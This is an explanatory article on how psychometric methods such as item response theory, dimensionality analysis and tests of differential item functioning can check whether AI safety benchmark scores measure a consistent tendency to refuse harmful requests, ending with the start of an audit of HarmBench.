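# Do AI Safety Benchmarks Measure the Same Thing Across Harm Domains and Phrasings?

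## What a safety score is supposed to measure

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed set of prompts, mostly requests for something harmful or sensitive, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers send the prompts to a model, a program labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the share of safe answers becomes the model's score. These scores appear in leaderboards and marketing, and they inform release decisions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on such pass-or-fail proportions.

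Suppose a model refuses 90% of a benchmark's harassment requests and 70% of its cybercrime requests. The model may be less safe about cybercrime. The cybercrime requests may instead be harder, for instance because their harmful purpose is less plain, so that any model would do worse on them. Or the cybercrime score may reflect something else, such as how well a model follows technical language. Yu and colleagues report a similar gap for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with refusal rates of 97.8% on self-harm, 95.1% on hate and toxicity, 84.8% on sexual content and 80.6% on violence and extremism. All three explanations are consistent with these rates.

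Most of the terms used here come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that studies tests. The *construct* is the property a test is meant to measure, here a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. An *item* is one prompt plus its scoring rule, since the same answer can pass under one rule and fail under another. The *judge* is the program that applies the rule. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks. Four use a language model as judge, two only match strings in the answer, and the other two use a trained classifier and a text-similarity measure.

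A *response matrix* is a table of the judge's verdicts, with one row per model and one column per item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, treats it as the basic data structure of every AI evaluation. A model's pass rate is the average of its row. A *latent trait*, written θ (theta), is a quantity that can't be observed directly, so an analyst estimates it from the pattern of passes and failures in the whole matrix. θ is easy to confuse with the construct it is meant to represent. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the construct, which is a theoretical attribute, from a latent dimension, which is a statistical axis that an analyst estimates to represent it. Software will produce a θ for almost any response matrix, so getting an estimate doesn't show that θ is a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

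### Two accounts of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that it becomes a problem whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute that has no operational definition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies this passage to AI. Unlike length, which can be measured with a ruler, a model's safety has no agreed measurement procedure.

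*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Applied to refusals, this means that models must differ in some disposition to decline harmful requests, and that those differences must cause the differences in their pass counts. If weak models pass the cybercrime items because they can't follow the technical language, the items fail the causal condition, even if the resulting ranking looks sensible. Many researchers would resist the paper's conclusion that validation should study the processes by which the attribute affects scores, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes.

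That conclusion conflicts with an older tradition, which Freiesleben (2026) defends for tests of language model capabilities in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. A nomological network is the set of lawful relations that link a construct to other constructs and to observations. On this view, evidence for a refusal test would include a high correlation with other refusal tests and a low correlation with tests of unrelated properties. Much of the statistical work on safety benchmarks supplies this kind of evidence, which a strict follower of the 2004 definition would consider incomplete however good the correlations were.

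Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that people validate a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, not the test itself. They should write down the inferences that lead from the responses to the claim, then check whether those inferences hold. More ambitious claims need more support. "The model refused 70% of these cybercrime prompts, according to this judge" needs hardly any. "The model refuses cybercrime requests less reliably than harassment requests" needs evidence that the two sets of prompts are comparable. "The model is safe enough to release" needs much more, including an assessment of the consequences if the claim is wrong. Kane adds that the more ambitious claims tend to be the useful ones, and that support for an interpretation doesn't automatically justify a use.

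Stewart and colleagues combine the two accounts when they audit a safety score. Their data are the passes and failures, and the claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently. Getting from the data to the claim requires assuming that one construct drives the responses. If several do, the score measures a blend of them. Anyone with a response matrix can check the consequences of this assumption. A failed check is informative under either account, but a successful one does not settle the causal half of the 2004 definition.

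### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict whether a test-taker passes an item. The simplest member, the one-parameter or Rasch model, needs a trait θ for each model and a difficulty b for each item:

P(pass) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When θ equals b, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as θ rises above b. On a safety benchmark, a "difficult" item is one that models rarely answer safely.

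The Rasch model has a convenient property. Divide one model's odds of passing an item by another model's odds, and the answer is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), with b gone from the formula. The comparison between the two models comes out the same whichever item the analyst picks. (It holds only if each item keeps its difficulty from one group of models or test condition to the next, a requirement known as measurement invariance.)

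Real items also differ in how sharply they separate safer models from less safe ones. The two-parameter model, or 2PL, adds a discrimination a for each item:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

If an item has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a model with θ = 0 has a σ(1.5 × (0 − 0.5)) = σ(−0.75) ≈ 0.32 probability of passing. For a model with θ = 1, the probability is σ(0.75) ≈ 0.68, so one unit of the trait raises the chance of a pass by 36 percentage points. With a = 0.5, the same unit would raise it by only 12.

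The three-parameter model puts a floor c under the curve, the lower asymptote:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

In school tests, the floor is the chance of guessing correctly, which is about 0.25 for a multiple-choice question with four options. A refusal item has nothing to guess, but it could still have a floor if a model is too weak to give a usable harmful answer and the judge marks its muddled response as safe. With a floor, b no longer marks the point of even odds.

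| Item | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| a = 1.5, b = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| a = 3, b = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| a = 1.5, b = 0.5, c = 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

A single trait can produce both the 90% and the 70%. Suppose every item has a = 1, the harassment items have b = −1.2, the cybercrime items have b = 0.15, and the model has θ = 1. The model refuses 90% of the harassment requests and 70% of the cybercrime requests, and the whole gap comes from the difference in b. A less safe model with θ = 0 would refuse 77% and 46%, and a very safe one with θ = 3 would refuse 99% and 95%. The gap shrinks from 31 points to 4 although the items are the same, which is a good reason not to compare percentage-point gaps across models.

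Suppose a second model refuses 70% of the harassment requests and 90% of the cybercrime requests. Apart from chance, a single θ for each model cannot explain both models' results. The model with the higher θ has a better chance of passing each item with positive discrimination, so it should lead in both domains. If the ranking instead reverses by more than chance, the domains differ in more than difficulty.

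This comparison cannot distinguish harder cybercrime items from a real weakness about cybercrime that all current models share. If every model in the matrix does worse on cybercrime, IRT records the items as difficult in either case, because the zero point of θ is a convention and b has meaning only relative to the models in the pool. Someone has to read the prompts to decide which explanation is right. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make a related point about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*: latent variable models describe differences between test-takers, and do not show that the trait is a cause within any one person. Likewise, a θ estimated from 200 language models is not evidence about what happens inside one of them when it refuses.

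### What the models add to a pass rate

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* explains that if the Rasch model is true, a pass rate captures all the information that a model's responses contain about θ, regardless of which items the model passed. Under the 2PL, each pass must be weighted by the item's discrimination, so two models that each pass seven items out of ten can end up with different values of θ.

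Safety items seem to differ in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted IRT models to the answers of up to 192 language models on their eight benchmarks. Discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Adding the floor parameter hardly helped. By one standard criterion, it improved the fit on only one benchmark, and by a stricter criterion, no model more complex than the 2PL came out best on any of them.

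IRT also shows how much information an item gives about a model at θ. Under the 2PL, this is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a pass. The item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 has information 0.49 at θ = 0, but only 0.05 at θ = 3, where nearly every answer is a pass. A benchmark full of such items is saturated for strong models, because they all score high and their percentages barely separate them. Because all calibrated items share a scale, an analyst can also compare models that answered different subsets of the items, which raw pass rates don't allow.

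The 2PL's item parameters are hard to estimate from a small number of models. Psychological tests often have thousands of test-takers, while even a large safety study has a couple of hundred models, and an item that happens to split them perfectly gets a discrimination estimate that grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by fitting the 2PL separately to two halves of their pool of models, then checking the 25 most discriminating items from one half in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible parameter values raised that to 68%. Item parameters estimated from small pools without such a correction are therefore suspect.

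Psychometricians disagree about whether the 2PL measures anything in the strict sense. One school accepts only the Rasch model, because when items differ in discrimination, each converts θ into odds at its own rate and the trait has no common unit. The other replies that throwing out items until the Rasch model fits wastes information, and that the 2PL is good enough for ranking. The argument is hard to settle by experiment with people, because nobody can answer the same question fifty times afresh, but a language model can. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, repeated sampling gives a direct estimate of a model's chance of passing an item, and the resulting table of probabilities shows whether a common unit exists. Finding one would establish only that the items measure some quantity. The lab's textbook gives the example of a coding benchmark with questions scraped from the web, which can pass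 this test and still measure memorisation.

### One dimension or several

All the formulas so far give each model a single θ. A test is *unidimensional* if one θ per model is enough. Treating a test this way also assumes *local independence*, which means that once θ is known, a model's responses to different items are unrelated. For a model with θ = 0 and two separate items like the one above, the chance of passing both is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10. If the second item is a light rewording of the first, the model will tend to pass both or fail both, and the chance of two passes is closer to 0.32. Items that share a template or a scenario can have the same effect. An analyst who ignores this dependence counts one piece of evidence several times, gets a θ that looks more precise than it is, and may mistake the cluster of related items for a separate trait. Analysts usually check for this by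 looking for pairs of items that still correlate after taking θ into account.

A multidimensional model gives each language model several traits and each item a discrimination on each of them:

P(pass) = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂) + …)

With two traits, the model that leads on harassment and trails on cybercrime has a high θ₁ and a low θ₂. But adding traits always improves the fit to the data at hand, so researchers need ways to tell a real trait from noise.

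One of these starts from the correlations between items. An eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is the amount of variation that lies along one axis. If ten items all correlate at 0.5 with each other, the first eigenvalue is 5.5 and the other nine are 0.5 each. If the ten items instead form two groups of five that correlate at 0.5 within each group and not at all between groups, there are two eigenvalues of 3. In real data, chance alone pushes some eigenvalues up, especially when items outnumber models. So Stewart and colleagues generate random matrices with the same shape and item pass rates as the real one, and count how many real eigenvalues exceed the random ones. If the data reflect a single trait plus noise, only one should. They rightly treat the result as a screening test, because pass-or-fail items of similar difficulty tend to correlate with one another and can look like a second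 dimension.

Factor loadings help show what a dimension represents. A loading is the weight that ties an item, or a whole benchmark, to a dimension. If the harassment items load heavily on one dimension and the cybercrime items on another, the dimensions can be named after those harms. The names are partly a choice, though, because an exploratory analysis estimates the loadings without specifying which items belong together, and researchers can rotate the axes without changing the fit. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers specify in advance which items belong to which dimension, then estimate how strongly the dimensions correlate. Two dimensions that correlate at 0.99 are one dimension for practical purposes, but if they correlate at 0.5, a single score would leave out a lot of information.

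The strongest check is prediction. The analyst hides a fifth of the cells in the response matrix, fits models with one, two or more dimensions to the rest, and has each predict the hidden passes and failures. Log-loss measures the error in these predictions, so lower is better. Predicting a 0.9 chance of a pass gives a log-loss of 0.11 if the response is a pass and 2.30 if it is a failure, while always predicting 0.5 gives 0.69. A dimension that only fitted noise will not improve predictions for the hidden cells. Stewart and colleagues caution that a better prediction from a model with more dimensions is evidence against a single trait, but doesn't establish that the extra dimension is a second construct with its own meaning.

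### How often benchmark authors check

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences through 2024. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence for construct validity, even though the reviewers could count an argument that the design better captures what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most articles defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and the review gives "harmlessness" as an example. The sample covers all kinds of benchmarks and predates the recent psychometric work on safety, so it is better evidence of general benchmarking habits than of the current state of safety testing. Yu and colleagues found that 38% of safety benchmarks ground their definitions or measures in an established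 framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One called validity "an extremely high bar" and was glad when colleagues at least attempted reliability, which he described as necessary for validity but not sufficient. Another had built a mental-health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, so he ran training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring them closer to agreement. Other interviewees would have kept the disagreement because they saw it as a fact about safety. That position is harder to reconcile with the 2004 definition of validity than with Kane's, because if experts can't agree which answers are harmful, it is unclear which attribute of the model the test is supposed to detect.

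## Testing whether items work the same way for different groups and conditions

Comparing two developers' models on a benchmark assumes that its prompts work the same way for both. This assumption fails if, for example, one developer trained its models on some of those prompts. Comparing a model's scores in two languages requires a similar assumption about the translations. Psychometricians have long worried about this problem in school and employment tests, because an item can be harder for one sex or ethnic group for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested.

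They call the condition that such comparisons need measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defined it with three quantities: a test-taker's responses x, the latent trait w behind them, and the group v that the test-taker belongs to. The responses are invariant with respect to v if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for every combination of values that can occur, where F is the probability distribution of the responses. Someone who knows the trait can then predict the responses just as well without knowing the group. For a single pass-or-fail item, with θ as the trait, the condition becomes

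P(pass | θ, group) = P(pass | θ)

Invariance allows the groups to differ in θ. One developer's models can be much safer than another's, as long as any two models with the same θ have the same chance of passing. Invariance holds only for a particular grouping. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between men and women but not after researchers split each sex by age. Similarly, a refusal test could be invariant between two developers but not between small and large models.

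### Four levels of invariance

Researchers check invariance by fitting a statistical model in each group and comparing its parameters. In factor analysis, the response y to an item depends on the trait through a straight line:

y = ν + λθ + ε

The intercept ν is the expected response when the trait θ is 0, and the loading λ is the change in the expected response for each unit of θ. The residual ε covers everything else, including noise and anything specific to that item. Each level of invariance adds a requirement to those of the level above it.

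| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers may then compare (continuous scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which trait | The general structure of the responses |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | How widely the trait varies within each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts ν | Average traits and average scores |
| Strict | Also the variance of ε | Whether test-takers with equal traits have equal chances of reaching a cut-off |

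*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance is not enough for pass-or-fail items, although many guides to invariance testing stop at that level. For such items, y is a hidden quantity, and a model passes when y crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold and loading are both 1 in each group, but the residual has a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. If the residuals are normally distributed, a model with θ = 0 has a 16% chance of passing in group A and a 31% chance in group B. At θ = 2, the chances are 84% and 69%. The larger residual variance flattens group B's curve, which would appear in IRT as lower discrimination.

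Tse and colleagues conclude that with pass-or-fail items, comparing average traits or raw pass rates requires strict invariance. In their simulations, unequal residual variances could raise the rate of falsely finding a group difference to 19.5%, against a conventional target of 5%. They also reviewed 31 articles from 2017 and 2018 that used factor analysis to test the invariance of categorical items, and 58% never tested strict invariance. Safety scores are mostly pass rates, so strict invariance is the relevant level here. In IRT terms, it means that each item's difficulty b and discrimination a are the same in every group.

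### DIF and impact

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single item, where models with the same θ pass at different rates depending on their group. DIF is *uniform* if the item's difficulty differs between groups but its discrimination doesn't. One group's log-odds of passing are then higher by the same amount at every θ.

DIF is *non-uniform* if the discrimination differs between groups. For example, an item might have b = 0.5 in both groups, but a = 0.5 in group A and a = 1.5 in group B. Group A's models then have the better chance at θ = 0 (44% against 32%), but group B's models do at θ = 1 (68% against 56%). Which group the item favours therefore depends on how safe the models are.

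A gap in pass rates alone is not evidence of DIF. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes DIF from *impact*, a real difference between the groups in the trait. Suppose models in low, middle and high bands of θ pass an item 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, whichever group they belong to. Group A has 2, 6 and 12 models in the three bands, and group B has 12, 6 and 2. A's overall pass rate is 75% and B's is 45%, although the item works the same way for both. The whole 30-point gap is impact, so dropping the item as unfair to B would discard good evidence that B's models are less safe.

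### A worked test

The standard way to separate the two is to compare only models of similar ability. In *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, Holland and Thayer (1986) adapted a method that combines several two-by-two tables and needs only counts. Analysts can't match models on θ itself, so they usually match them on total test score.

Suppose there are ten models from group A and ten from group B in each of three score bands, and these are the results on one item:

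| Band | A passes | B passes | A passes × B failures ÷ 20 | A failures × B passes ÷ 20 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 2 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 7 | 5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.33 |
| High | 9 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.25 |
| Sum | 20 | 15 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.43 |

The common odds ratio is the ratio of the two sums, 4.25 / 1.75 ≈ 2.4, so the odds of a pass are about 2.4 times as high for a model from A as for a model from B in the same band. An item without DIF would have a ratio near 1. Under the Rasch model, the logarithm of the ratio, here 0.89, estimates how much harder the item is for B on the θ scale.

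Sixty models are too few to be sure of this. If the item had no DIF, we would expect A to have 17.5 passes, but it has 20. With the usual continuity correction, the Mantel-Haenszel chi-squared statistic is 1.32 (p = 0.25). A 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 8. With twice as many models and the same pass rates, the result would be borderline.

Whether an analyst flags the item therefore depends on the rule. The Educational Testing Service, where Holland and Thayer worked, sorts items into three classes, and the Winsteps manual page *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* gives the cut-offs in log-odds. DIF is moderate to large if it is at least 0.64 and significantly above 0.43, slight to moderate if it is at least 0.43 and significantly different from zero, and otherwise negligible. At 0.89, the item is well over both cut-offs, but it fails both significance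 tests, so its DIF is classed as negligible. The DIF function in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* (2026), part of a software library for evaluating AI, flags any item whose effect exceeds about 0.43 in either direction, without testing significance, so it would flag this one. Because AI research typically uses small pools of models, a rule based on size alone will flag a lot of noise, while the stricter rule will miss real problems.

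Logistic regression is an alternative that also detects non-uniform DIF. The analyst predicts the log-odds of a pass from the matching score S, the group G (1 for A and 0 for B) and their product:

log-odds(pass) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

If β₃ is zero, β₂ is the uniform DIF. A nonzero β₃ means the item separates safer models from less safe ones more sharply in one group than in the other. If we leave out the product term and code the bands as −1, 0 and 1, the example gives β₂ = 0.89 (p = 0.14), which is again an odds ratio of 2.43. Fitting the two groups separately gives similar slopes, 1.29 per band for A and 1.39 for B, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF.

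Suppose instead that A's passes had been 4, 5 and 6. A would do better than B in the low band and worse in the high band, but the common odds ratio would be exactly 1, so the Mantel-Haenszel test would show no difference between them. The regression slopes would differ greatly, at 0.41 for A and 1.39 for B, though sixty models would again be too few to establish that difference.

Both tests depend on the total score being a good substitute for θ. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, describes Holland and Thayer's result that, under the Rasch model, an item with identical curves in both groups satisfies the null hypothesis of the Mantel-Haenszel test. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that safety items differ in discrimination, so models with the same total can differ in θ. If one group is safer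 overall, matching on total score may not remove all of that difference, and what remains can look like DIF.

### Anchor items and circularity

Another weakness of the matching score is that the items it comes from may have DIF themselves. Suppose a test has five Rasch items. Four are harder for group B by 1 unit of θ, and the fifth works the same way for both groups, so the average item is 0.8 harder for B. An analyst who assumes that DIF averages out to zero will put B's models 0.8 lower on the trait than they really are. Relative to that baseline, the four faulty items look only 0.2 too hard for B, which is below the cut-off, while the sound item looks 0.8 too easy, so the analyst would flag only the sound item.

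The usual solution is to choose *anchor items*, which the analyst assumes work the same way in every group, and measure the other items against them. If the anchor is the fifth item, which is sound, the analysis gives the right answer. If the anchor is one of the four faulty items, the other three look fine, the fifth looks 1 unit too easy for B, and B's models look 1 unit less safe than they are. These analyses all fit the responses equally well, so the analyst can use the responses to compare the DIF of different items but not to identify which items have none.

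Choosing anchors from the data under test is therefore circular. Analysts often start with all the items, drop those that look suspicious, recompute the matching score and repeat. This works if most items are sound and the faulty ones stand out, but in the example it would drop the fifth item and keep the rest. A similar problem arises when testers use questions shared by two forms of an exam to put the scores on one scale. Michaelides applied the Mantel-Haenszel statistic to such questions because the quality of the link depends on them. Better evidence for an anchor comes from outside the response matrix. For example, a reviewer could pick requests whose harm is plain in any culture before seeing any results, or an analyst could choose anchors using one set of models and test the other items on another set.

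If every item is harder for B by the same amount, no DIF test can detect it, because the whole shift becomes part of the estimated difference in θ.

### What the tools can test when the test-takers are AI models

The easiest way to adapt group comparisons from educational testing is to treat each model as a test-taker and group the models by developer. An analyst could test whether the items of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, work the same way for one company's models as for everyone else's. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that analysts cannot assume such invariance, because developers fine-tune their models to different degrees and on different data. They also point out that no one has defined the population that a sample of language models is supposed to represent. One popular leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were versions of a few pre-trained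 ones. The p-values above can be much too small because they assume independent test-takers, and fine-tuned copies of the same model are not independent.

Unlike developers, languages and wordings are conditions, and the same model can answer in all of them. MultiJail, for instance, has the same harmful requests in ten languages, and other studies reword each request. Invariance testing allows for this, since Wu, Li and Zumbo count the same respondents at different times as groups. Each model can serve as its own match, which is a big advantage over comparing developers. For each request, an analyst can take the models that passed in only one of two languages and see which language more of them passed in.

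Dividing test-takers by sex or country does not change their ability, but changing a prompt's format can change both the task's difficulty and the model's capability. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, treats each prompt configuration (a particular order and format of the answer options, for example) as a group, and separates the overall effect of each prompt feature from shifts specific to individual tasks. Across 6,005 configurations, the scores of five open-weight models depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive to it than others. A small set of tasks also had difficulty shifts of their own, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks.

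The same separation is useful for safety tests. If translating the requests into another language lowers the log-odds of refusal by about the same amount on every request, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the model is less cautious in that language or all the translated requests are harder to recognise as harmful. If a few requests change much more than the others, those requests have DIF, and a bilingual reviewer should read them first.

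Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) can't compare harm domains, because they need the same items across groups or conditions, and harassment requests and cybercrime requests are different items. An analyst can instead check whether the models that do well in one domain also do well in the other, which is a question about dimensionality. An analyst can still test for DIF between developers within each domain, but that won't show whether a model is worse at refusing cybercrime requests than harassment requests.

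### Why a gap between domains has no unique explanation

This limit follows from the IRT formula. Give each model a separate trait θ_d for each domain d, so that its chance of passing an item in that domain is σ(a(θ_d − b)). Then choose any number k, and add it to every model's trait in that domain and to the difficulty of every item in it:

a((θ_d + k) − (b + k)) = a(θ_d − b)

The k cancels, so every predicted probability stays the same. No response matrix can provide evidence for one value of k over another, however many models and items it has.

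In the earlier example, the model refused 90% of harassment requests and 70% of cybercrime requests. Its trait was 1 in both domains, and the cybercrime items were harder, with b = 0.15 instead of −1.2. Setting k = −1.35 for cybercrime lowers b for those items to −1.2, the same as for harassment, and lowers the model's cybercrime trait to −0.35. The predictions are still 90% and 70%, but the whole gap is now explained by the model's behaviour instead of the items' difficulty. Any split of the gap between these two explanations fits equally well. Software usually picks one by fixing the average trait at zero in each domain, which amounts to assuming that the models in the pool are, on average, equally safe about both kinds of harm.

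Dividing the gap requires linking the two scales. Having the same models answer both sets of items isn't enough, because using them as the link assumes that their average tendency to refuse is the same in both domains, which is what the comparison is supposed to test. Experts could instead rate how plainly harmful each request is and match requests across domains on those ratings. This would produce a usable link, but the result would depend on which harassment and cybercrime requests the experts consider equally harmful.

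Some comparisons are valid even when nothing links the two domains' scales. If a second model has the first model's two refusal rates reversed, then with a = 1 throughout, the first model's log-odds are 1.35 higher for harassment than for cybercrime, and the second model's are 1.35 lower. Adding k to the cybercrime scale shifts both models' traits equally, so the difference of 2.7 between their gaps stays the same. The data can therefore support the claim that the first model is weaker on cybercrime *relative to the second*. If the two domains have different units as well as different zero points, the 2.7 is no longer meaningful, but the models still rank in opposite orders on the two domains.

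### From a flag to a cause

Several different causes can produce the same odds ratio for a flagged item. The item could be badly translated, one developer could have trained on that exact prompt, or the judge could misread the style in which that developer's models refuse. The developer could also have a more permissive policy on that topic. In that case the difference in behaviour is real, and removing the item would make the benchmark worse.

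Meredith suspected that item bias usually comes from additional latent variables that the test's makers don't care about. For example, a cybercrime item that also demands technical vocabulary would favour the group of models that knows more of it, even among models with the same tendency to refuse. He also showed that some kinds of bias can't be statistically distinguished from natural group differences in what only that item measures. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* goes further and treats invariance as a causal matter that researchers should reason about with causal diagrams. Either way, someone has to read the request, the answers and the judge's verdicts before deciding what to do with an item.

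Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, measured how well statistical flags guide this kind of reading. The flags don't compare groups, so they are not DIF tests. They are based on the common practice of reporting a model's mean score. If the mean captures all the information in the responses about a model, the Rasch model must hold, and then no two items can be negatively correlated. An item is therefore a candidate for review if it correlates poorly with the others, so that generally strong models tend to fail it while weak ones pass.

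The researchers applied this method to nine benchmarks and had people with relevant expertise review the fifty most suspicious items in each. In the best case, 42 of the fifty (84%) were faulty. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 items as faulty in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so fifty items chosen at random there would include four or five on average. Among the flagged GSM8K items, the reviewer also found 16 faulty ones that the earlier review had missed. But none of the signals tried found every known fault, and the 84% covers only the items at the top of the list, so it does not measure how many faulty items the method left unflagged.

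AIR-Bench, which covers categories of harm from government regulations and company policies, was the safety benchmark among the nine. One of its original authors reviewed the flagged items. One request for a negative stereotype used a slang word with two meanings. Models that took the wrong meaning wrote something harmless and passed, so a worse understanding of English led to a better safety score. Other requests broke off in the middle, and the grading instructions were lax for some requests and strict for others. Several of these faults would be hard to spot without reading the models' answers.

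Grading faults can be more common than bad questions. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K items, they found about 30 faulty ones, and 93% of the faults were in the grading. In one case, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such faults also affect rankings. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after researchers revised the benchmark.

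The method's starting assumption is a particular problem for safety benchmarks. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that if a test measures several traits, sound items can correlate negatively. A handful of good cybercrime items in a benchmark made up mostly of harassment requests could look suspicious only because they measure something else. Detection also improved with a larger and more varied pool of models. The researchers recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, but they had only 41 for AIR-Bench's 5,693 items.

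### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Many psychometricians consider invariance a precondition for any valid comparison of groups. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) disagree in *Why full, partial or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*. They describe differential item functioning (DIF) as an interaction between items and groups, like a drug that helps some patients more than others. Such a drug still has an average effect, and two groups still have an average difference over a set of items. Removing an item also changes what the test measures if the item's DIF reflects something relevant to the construct.

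They also criticize the most popular remedy, *partial invariance*, which gives the items with DIF separate parameters in each group, so that those items stop contributing to the comparison. With more than two groups, Poland and Germany might be compared on different items from Poland and Austria. The method also assumes that a few items have large DIF and the rest have none, but in Robitzsch and Lüdtke's experience with long cognitive tests, DIF is usually spread over many items in both directions. The five-item example above supports their general point that the responses can't determine which items to trust. They still want evidence that translations are equivalent, and they consider invariance tests useful for finding items that need attention.

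In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection to invariance testing. They study surveys of values in many countries and argue that scales with fixed end points produce non-invariance by arithmetic alone when countries have very different averages. The same effect can occur with pass-or-fail items. If models pass one item 98% of the time and another 50% of the time, the ordinary correlation between the items cannot exceed 0.14, however closely related they are. In a group where both pass rates are 50%, it could reach 1. A difference in correlations between a very safe group of models and a less safe one may therefore only reflect how close the safe group's pass rates are to 100%. Welzel and colleagues propose judging a measure by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts.

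Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that models designed for categorical responses, such as IRT, already deal with the arithmetic. IRT does so by using log-odds instead of raw percentages. This answers much of the objection, although no model can recover information from an item that every test-taker in a group passes. They also argue that the proposed alternative is circular, because comparing how a score relates to other variables in different countries already assumes that the score is comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make a related objection in the title of their paper, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. A score can predict what it should within each group and still be shifted upwards in one of them. Welzel and colleagues respond in *Against the Mainstream* (2023) that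 the artefact makes standard invariance tests inconclusive when group averages are far apart. They mainly criticise the standard form of multi-group factor analysis.

Whether a comparison needs invariance depends on its purpose. *The mismeasure of culture* traces the strict standards for invariance to concerns about fairness in high-stakes tests of individuals, and argues that they rarely suit comparisons of cultures. A regulator who wants to know which of two models refused more of 400 particular requests can compare the pass rates without establishing invariance. But the pass rates alone aren't enough to show a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Robitzsch and Lüdtke's defence of averages is strongest when the set of items is fixed and is itself what people care about, as with an established questionnaire. Users of AI models make requests beyond the benchmark's 400, so it matters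 whether another 400 would have put the same model ahead.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke recommend treating non-invariance as an additional source of uncertainty in the comparison, which testers call linking error. If DIF varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the scale of θ, a comparison based on 25 items has a linking error of about 0.6/√25 = 0.12, and testing more models won't reduce it. With 400 items the error falls to 0.03, but only if the items are independent. If the 400 items were written from 25 templates, the error could be much closer to 0.12.

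## HarmBench: seven harm domains in one score

HarmBench combines requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and several other harms into a single score. Stewart and colleagues used the tools above to check whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results of 81 language models, and concluded that it could not. Much of the misfit seems to come from the items that ask for copyrighted text. The evidence that the other harms need separate scores is weaker.

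### How the benchmark works

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to compare automated attacks on language models, which required a wide range of requests that a model ought to refuse. They had GPT-4 summarize the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies, then used the summary as a guide while writing requests by hand. They removed or altered requests that many people would make for harmless reasons. This produced 510 requests, of which 400 are text only. The audit excludes the other 110, which include an image.

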